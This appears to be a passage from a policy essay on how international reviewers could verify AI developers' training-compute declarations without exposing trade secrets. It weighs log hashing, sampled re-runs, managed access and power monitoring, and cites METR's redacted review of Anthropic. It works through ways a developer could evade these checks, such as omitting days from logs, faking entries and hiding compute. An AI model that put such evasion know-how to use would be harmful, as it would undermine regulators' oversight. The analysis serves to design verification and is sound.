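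A team with no members from the rival states also needs people whom both sides consider neutral, and they may be hard to find. Iran's refusal of French and German inspectors suggests that it didn't regard American allies as neutral. China might not regard a team from Britain, Canada and Japan as neutral either, particularly if some of its members had worked for American developers. Experts from Brazil, India or Switzerland might be more acceptable, but fewer of them will have seen a frontier training run.

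Paired leads could also deadlock, because UNFCCC teams work by consensus. An American lead reviewer could block a finding against an American developer, and a Chinese one could refuse to clear it. A compute-review body would need to decide by majority and give reviewers the right to publish a dissent. If the Chinese reviewer dissented from every clean report on an American company, other governments would soon stop taking the dissents seriously.

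The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for observers at inspections, defined in the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists as representatives of the state that requested the inspection or of a third state. It gives them almost the same immunities as inspectors, including protection for their papers. If compute reviews copied that rule, a Chinese official could leave an American developer's office with notes that nobody could check. Observers of a compute review should therefore take no notes out of the room, but they should have the right to ask the team to look at a particular week or cluster, because an observer who can only watch won't reassure Beijing very much.

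On these assumptions, the team with rival observers is the best choice for early reviews. That could change if the body could show reviewers less of the log. If this cut the Chinese lead reviewer's leak risk to 2 per cent, the same as the observer's, the paired team's total risk would fall to 5.9 per cent, below that of the team with an observer. Beijing would still find the paired team more convincing.

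### How far Washington and Beijing have got

The two governments are discussing AI in much more general terms. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reports that they agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. In September they agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", which gives neither side a right to check anything. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), use nearly identical wording.

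The White House had said that the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the US and China had launched it (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips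 and export controls also remain. These disputes matter for compute reviews because a log of a Chinese developer's chips could help Washington find out which export controls had failed.

The dialogue could start with each government naming 20 third-country experts whom it would accept, since these lists are less sensitive than a log. The two governments could then compare lists. If they had only three names in common, negotiators would know they needed to train more people before arguing about access.

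Even a list of reviewers would arouse some suspicion. The former American officials in Chow's article supported the AI talks partly because the United States could use them to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably expect to learn something too, and each side will assume that anyone the other sends to read a training log has also been asked to gather intelligence.

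## Examining training logs without exposing trade secrets

Reviewers need only a small part of a training log to check a compute declaration, and most of what a competitor would want to steal is in the rest. But someone can still infer a secret by combining the compute total with public facts.

The World Trade Organization's intellectual property rules contain a usable test of what counts as a secret. As the UNFCCC summarised them in 2002, information qualifies if people in the field can't readily get it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it. A developer's training settings would normally pass this test, but the make of its chips usually wouldn't.

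### What a training log holds

| Field | Use in a compute count | What it could tell a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Essential | Size of the cluster, and possible breaches of export controls |
| Start, end and interruptions | Essential | How reliable the cluster is, and when a new model may appear |
| Number format | Essential | Part of how the developer saves computation |
| Operations per second achieved | Essential | How good the developer's engineers are |
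| Parameters and tokens | Useful as a second estimate | The basic design of the model |
| Electricity used | Useful as a cross-check | Little |
| Training settings and mix of data | None, unless reviewers re-run part of the training | Methods a competitor could copy |
| Results during training | Very little | How well those methods work |
| Saved copies of the model | None, unless reviewers re-run part of the training | The model itself |

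Take a run on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40 per cent of peak for 100 days (8.64 million seconds):

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 8,640,000 ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations

AI researchers often estimate the same total in another way, from the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the tokens, or fragments of text, that it trains on:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

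The computer does about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the model. If the developer publishes its total, and a competitor already knows that the model has 500 billion parameters, the competitor can solve for the tokens:

6.9 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 500 billion) ≈ 23 trillion tokens

The answer is approximate because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and later stages of training don't follow the formula closely. But 23 trillion is probably close enough to help a competitor decide how much text to buy. A competitor that knew the number of chips and the dates instead could work out the 40 per cent, which shows how efficiently the developer runs its cluster.

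A vaguer statement such as "below 10²⁶" reveals less, because the competitor can infer only that the model trained on fewer than about 33 trillion tokens. For most purposes, other governments need to know only which side of the threshold a run falls on. A compute-review body could therefore let its reviewers see the exact total and publish only whether it is above or below the threshold.

To compare the possible forms of access, suppose the developer trained the model for 160 days but deliberately left the first 60 out of the log. The declared total of 6.9 × 10²⁵ is below California's threshold, but the true total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ is above it.

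### A redacted summary: METR's assessment of Anthropic

A developer can summarize its records and leave out whatever it considers secret. This discloses only what the developer chooses to release, but the 60 missing days would still be unaccounted for. The summary is more credible if an outsider has seen the full records first.

Anthropic has tried letting an outside reviewer see internal records without exposing trade secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, saw many of the records that an audit of a compute declaration would need, though it was not conducting such an audit.

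METR's assessment of Anthropic took two or three people eleven weeks, starting on 12 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes measurements from different stages of training and the compute used in each. Anthropic could decline individual requests, as Brinsa (2026) noted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and METR did not ask for or receive a chance to try the unreleased models.

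Anthropic could also redact anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists the main gaps as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on the redacted material.

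METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers could see both judgements but couldn't check them against the best evidence, and METR acknowledged that they had to rely on its word more than was ideal.

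The access still revealed uncertainty that Anthropic's public statement left out. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Compute declarations are open to the same problem, because a developer that estimates 9.9 × 10²⁵ can truthfully report "below 10²⁶" while its own engineers think the real figure may be higher.

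Two details of the arrangement would be unacceptable in a treaty. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A compute-review body would need the right to finish any check it starts and to come back for later reviews regardless of what its last report said.

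METR handled one conflict of interest well. A team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

### Supervised reading on the developer's premises

Reviewers could read the log on the developer's computer, in a room at the developer's office. They would leave their phones outside, and any notes would stay in the building. This needs no new technology. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company already gives METR access like an employee's, and it describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive.

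The reviewers' memories are the main source of leaks. Although nobody can memorise a data set, a few details such as "40 per cent, 8-bit, 23 trillion tokens" are easy to remember. Good habits help prevent careless leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, animal codenames for unreleased models, and practice interviews in which new staff learn to deflect awkward questions. Staff may not confirm that they lack access to something, since that would narrow down what they do have access to. METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses. A similar log at the UNFCCC would have helped anyone trying to judge how well its code works.

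None of this stops a reviewer who intends to pass information to a government. A careful reader could also still miss that the first 60 days were left out of the log, because the developer would have renumbered day 61 as day 1 to make the log look complete.

The first loss value in a training log is harmless to disclose and might reveal that the developer left out earlier training. Loss measures a model's error in predicting text. An untrained model assigns almost equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, so its loss is roughly the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, or about 11.5 for 100,000 tokens. If the first logged loss is 2, the model had already been trained elsewhere. Reviewers could request that one value without seeing the rest of the results. However, a developer that expected the request could fabricate the first day's entries, and reviewers could not detect this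 from the file alone.

### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under managed access, the host decides how inspectors see a site but must still let them answer the question that prompted the inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a host facing a challenge inspection (one that another member requests because it suspects a breach) to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The host may limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present. It can also ask inspectors to pick some buildings at random instead of entering them all. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way.

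Most of these rules carry over to a training log. The developer could black out the training settings and show the columns for chips, hours and operations per second. Reviewers would choose which days to read. If the cheating developer had to invent records for 60 of the 160 days, and reviewers picked 12 days at random, the chance that they would pick none of the invented records would be well under 1 per cent. Reviewers would still have to recognise that a record was invented.

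*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes still narrower inspections, in which inspectors would look only at randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring equipment. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would go further and let states request challenge inspections of sites they suspect of exceeding a compute threshold.

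Chemical weapons inspectors use managed access in exercises and at some industrial sites, but by 2025 no state had ever requested a challenge inspection. Nobody therefore knows how well the rules would work if a host had something to hide, which weakens the precedent.

### Secrecy rules and penalties at the IAEA and the OPCW

Both arms control bodies protect secrets more strictly than the UNFCCC does, mainly because they employ their inspectors.

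| | UNFCCC | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is secret | The Party | The agency must protect what it learns through inspections, with narrow exceptions | The member state or the Director-General |
| Most sensitive papers | The Party may keep them | The state may keep sensitive design information on its own premises | The host may remove or cover them |
| Suspected leak | The code sets out no investigation | The Additional Protocol requires a procedure | The Director-General must investigate if a member state alleges a breach |
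| Penalty | Removal and a ban from reviews | Discipline, up to dismissal | Discipline, up to dismissal, and possible loss of immunity for a serious breach |
| Report to members on the secrecy rules | Not required by the code | Periodic review by the board | Every year |

According to the UNFCCC paper, each job description at the OPCW specifies what confidential information the holder may see, so an inspector's access doesn't depend on a manager's decision during a review. Staff remain bound to secrecy after they leave.

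A compute-review body should copy the OPCW's duty to investigate leaks. The threat of dismissal would do little to deter a reviewer from selling a training method, and the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff. A developer would probably ask for compensation from a common fund, and governments would then have to agree on how to value a trade secret without describing it.

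The IAEA's rule on sensitive design information may be the most useful. A state doesn't have to hand the documents over, provided that inspectors can come back and read them again. UNFCCC reviewers who have to settle a dispute after a visit can't go back to reread documents. Compute reviewers could reread a training log without the developer handing it over, if the developer had to keep the log unchanged for some years.

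### Committing to log files with a hash

A developer can use a cryptographic hash to prove that it kept a log unchanged, without showing the log to anyone. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the code.

Each evening, the developer would calculate a hash of that day's log and send the hash to the compute-review body. Months later, reviewers could pick a day, read its log on the developer's premises and calculate the hash again. If the two hashes match, the developer hasn't edited the log since that evening.

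A hash reveals almost nothing about a file's contents, as long as the developer adds random characters to each file before hashing it. Without them, a competitor could guess the contents of a short file, hash each guess and look for a match.

Software companies have used hashes for decades, so this could start immediately. But a developer can hash a false log as easily as a true one, and the cheating developer could wait until day 61 to start sending hashes. Reviewers should therefore receive a hash every day from every large cluster, whatever the cluster is doing. The developer would then have to fabricate records of other work every day for 60 days, before it knew which days the reviewers would choose or which other records they would compare.

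Chips could eventually do some of this themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that occasionally save a snapshot of their memory, or a hash of it, with a digital signature. It estimated in mid-2025 that such chips were one to five years away.

### Re-running sampled segments of the training

Reviewers can test whether a log is true by repeating part of the training. They start from a saved copy of the model, train it with the recorded data and settings, and check whether they reach the next saved copy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) requires that running the declared work produce the claimed result and, separately, that nobody be able to fake an equally convincing record with fewer resources.

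If reviewers re-run each segment with probability *p*, and *k* segments are false, then:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Reviewers could divide the 100-day run into 2,400 one-hour segments and re-run 1 per cent of them. They would catch a developer that had faked 100 segments about 63 per cent of the time, and one that had faked 300 about 95 per cent of the time. The re-runs would take 480,000 GPU-hours, or roughly US$1 million at US$2 an hour.

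Every segment the cheating developer declared really happened, though, so every sample would pass. Reviewers would catch the developer only if they always re-ran the first segment from an untrained model and checked that each segment began exactly where the previous one had ended. Without these checks, a developer could also combine pieces of different runs, an attack that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns about.

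*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that links the segments this way. At every update, the system takes a quick mathematical fingerprint of the model and adds it to a signed chain of records. It then replays a random sample of updates. On a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The published certificate doesn't disclose the training method.

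The system isn't ready for a treaty. The model in the example is 250 times larger than the largest one Liu and Sharma tested. Their fast version also assumes that the trainer can't forge or alter a disguised program running on the trainer's own machines. They designed the system to make machine learning papers more trustworthy, and the assumption is reasonable for an academic who wants a place on a leaderboard, but not for a government with a good intelligence service.

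A re-run also puts the most valuable items in the log at risk, because someone has to load the data, the settings and the saved model. The re-run would have to happen on the developer's site or in a building that both sides trust.

### A secure facility that releases only the answer

The simplest approach is to have an independent accountant examine the logs and keep the details confidential. According to the UNFCCC paper, chemical companies have sent their fluorocarbon production and sales figures to independent accountants since 1976, and the accountants publish only the combined figures. Similarly, a firm trusted by both the US and Chinese governments could read a training log and report only that the compute used was below 10²⁶ operations. Finding such a firm would be as hard as finding neutral reviewers.

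A computer could take the accountant's place. The log would go into a sealed machine running a program that both governments had inspected. The program would calculate the total, and the machine would release one agreed answer. American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on similar equipment for nuclear weapons from the 1990s. It was designed to measure plutonium in a closed container and show only a red or green light. No treaty has put it into use, partly because each side worried about what the other might have hidden in the electronics.

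Such a machine would need only a cheap computer to do the plain calculation. It would leak very little, but it would accept any log it received, including one with 60 days missing. For that reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes giving the full training record to a mutually trusted data centre that could re-run parts of it, but no such data centre exists.

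Cryptography might one day make the building unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker confirm that a calculation is correct without seeing the inputs. In November 2026, Anthropic and its partners released FlashProve, which proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports a successful test on a model with 400 billion parameters, which took about 72 times the normal amount of computing per GPU, and 94 times under the heaviest load.

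FlashProve covers replies, not training. If a proof of training also took 72 times as much computation as the training itself, proving the example run would take about 3.5 billion GPU-hours, or US$7 billion. Liu and Sharma describe existing proofs of training as usually too slow to be practical and cite one that needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. These proofs could improve quickly, but a treaty designed in 2026 should not depend on them.

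*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that, among many technical tools, those best suited to a treaty mostly still need research or are speculative, while those ready now are of little use for one.

### Chips and hours outside the log

A developer could cheat more effectively by doing the first 60 days of work at another data centre. Checks on the declared cluster's log would not find that work directly. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) calls this the problem of completeness: inspectors must account for every chip that could train a model. It proposes looking for the missing work in the national grid's electricity records, but does not cover power generated off the grid.

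The half-trained model would also have to reach the declared cluster. At two bytes per parameter, 500 billion parameters take up a terabyte. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of everything that passes through a data centre's connection to the outside world, which would leave evidence of a transfer that size unless somebody carried the model in on a disk.

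Power readings can miss a lot of hidden computing, even at a declared site. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured Nvidia A100 chips and calculated how much hidden work a power reading can't rule out. They found that a determined cheat could hide at least 41 per cent of the declared machines' capacity. When inspectors could re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, this fell to about 6 per cent in the best case. If capacity means theoretical peak, 41 per cent of the example cluster's capacity over 100 days is 7 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to double the declared total. Adding 6 per cent, about 10²⁵ operations, would leave the run safely below the threshold.

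### One procedure, from declaration to published finding

The procedure proposed below uses only methods that work in 2026 and assumes the team described earlier, with reviewers from third countries and an observer from the rival state.

1. **Registration.** Each developer registers every cluster above an agreed size and sends the body a hash of its log every day, even when the cluster is idle or serving customers.
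2. **Declaration.** Within 30 days of finishing a run, the developer states whether the total was above or below the threshold. It gives the dates, the number format and the stages of training it counted. The treaty has to settle which stages count, including any computing used to generate training text, or developers will each choose the most convenient answer.
3. **Selection.** The observer and the lead reviewers each choose six days at random, from the whole period since the cluster's last declared run. The developer learns which days only when the team arrives.
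4. **Reading.** At the developer's office, the team checks the hashes and reads the essential columns for those days. It also sees the first loss entry. The developer may black out everything else, but for each item it has to explain in general terms what it has hidden and why that would help a competitor.
5. **Calculation.** A program that both governments have inspected adds up the full log on a computer with no network connection. It shows the team the total and any days that look odd.
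6. **Cross-check.** The team compares the total with electricity bills and chip purchase records, which it gets from the suppliers directly.
7. **Re-running.** If something doesn't fit, the team may ask the developer to re-run particular segments on site while a reviewer watches. This should stay optional until someone has tested it on very large models.
8. **Publication.** The developer has ten working days to point out secrets in the draft. It may ask for a detail to come out, but it can't remove the conclusion, the list of checks or the statement of what it withheld.

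Someone has to settle disputes over the last step. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers saw both the redacted and the unredacted drafts. A compute-review body could give both versions to one senior staff member who took no part in the review, and let that person decide.

A clean finding might read like this:

> The developer declared that run Heron used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The team read the logs from twelve days that it chose, recalculated the total from the full log, and compared it with suppliers' records of electricity and chips. It found no conflict with the declaration. The developer withheld training settings, which the team did not need. The team did not re-run any training or look for undeclared data centres.

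The last sentence matters most to a rival government, because it says where to point its own satellites.

Refusing access needs to have a fixed consequence. The Kyoto Protocol replaced a missing figure with a cautious estimate, so a country whose true emissions were higher than the estimate might have preferred to withhold the figure. A compute-review body can avoid this by assuming the physical maximum, with every registered chip running at full speed every day since the last declared run. For the example cluster over 160 days, that comes to 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations, or about twice as much if the review team couldn't confirm the number format. The chips couldn't have performed more operations than that, so refusing access would never give the cluster a figure below its true one.

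> The developer did not show the team its records of operations per second. Under the rule on refused access, the body treats run Heron as having used 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations. This is not a finding that the declaration was false.

An honest developer with a very valuable secret could accept this and take on the duties that apply above the threshold. The rule works less well if a treaty bans large runs altogether, because assigning the assumed figure would amount to an accusation. In that case, governments should hear from the developer before deciding what follows.

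### Objections from developers, rivals and security agencies

Developers will object that any access invites theft, and companies in other industries have used the same objection to block or weaken inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared for their trade secrets. Negotiations over those inspections collapsed in 2001, though the companies weren't the only reason.

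The procedure gives them a partial answer. A reviewer never sees the training settings or the data unless a re-run becomes necessary, and developers already share those secrets with many employees who may later join a competitor. But reviewers would still learn the cluster's efficiency, which could help a competitor. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's assessment on similar grounds, arguing that the details could show other labs how to go faster. Anthropic had still let METR see the redacted details, but it's doubtful that it would have shown them to a team that included a Chinese observer.

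A rival state will worry about forgery and collusion. If the developer's government is helping it to cheat, the electricity company and the chip supplier may be helping too. For an American developer, both will probably be American firms. Daily hashes and random selection make a conspiracy harder to run, because more people have to agree on the same story in advance, but they can't rule it out. China would have to combine the finding with its own intelligence, as governments do with nuclear inspections, and could use the finding to decide which dates and sites to examine.

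Rivals might also demand to read the log themselves. The Montreal Protocol gives its members the right to see each other's confidential data if they promise in writing to protect it. By 2002, no government had used that right, according to the UNFCCC paper. Nobody had much reason to spy on refrigerant production, so its disuse is weak evidence about AI. The right would be too dangerous in a compute treaty, so the observer would replace it.

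Security agencies have the strongest objections. A register of large clusters is a list of targets for sabotage, and a program supplied by an international body could carry malicious code into a developer's network. The developer can manage the risk of malicious code by copying the log onto a separate computer, running the program there and destroying the disk afterwards. The register is harder to protect, although governments can probably already find most very large data centres from satellite images and electricity use.

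Military work is the hardest case. An intelligence agency that rents part of a commercial cluster won't want foreign reviewers to see when it was busy. The body could let the developer mark those hours as "government use" without further detail, but then the cheating developer would mark its 60 missing days the same way. A limit on such hours, perhaps 5 per cent of a cluster's time in a year, would allow about 18 days' use of the whole cluster. At 40 per cent of peak, that is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, too few to take the declared run over the threshold. Agencies that need more time would have to use their own clusters, and if a treaty exempted those clusters, any government could avoid review by moving its largest training runs to them.
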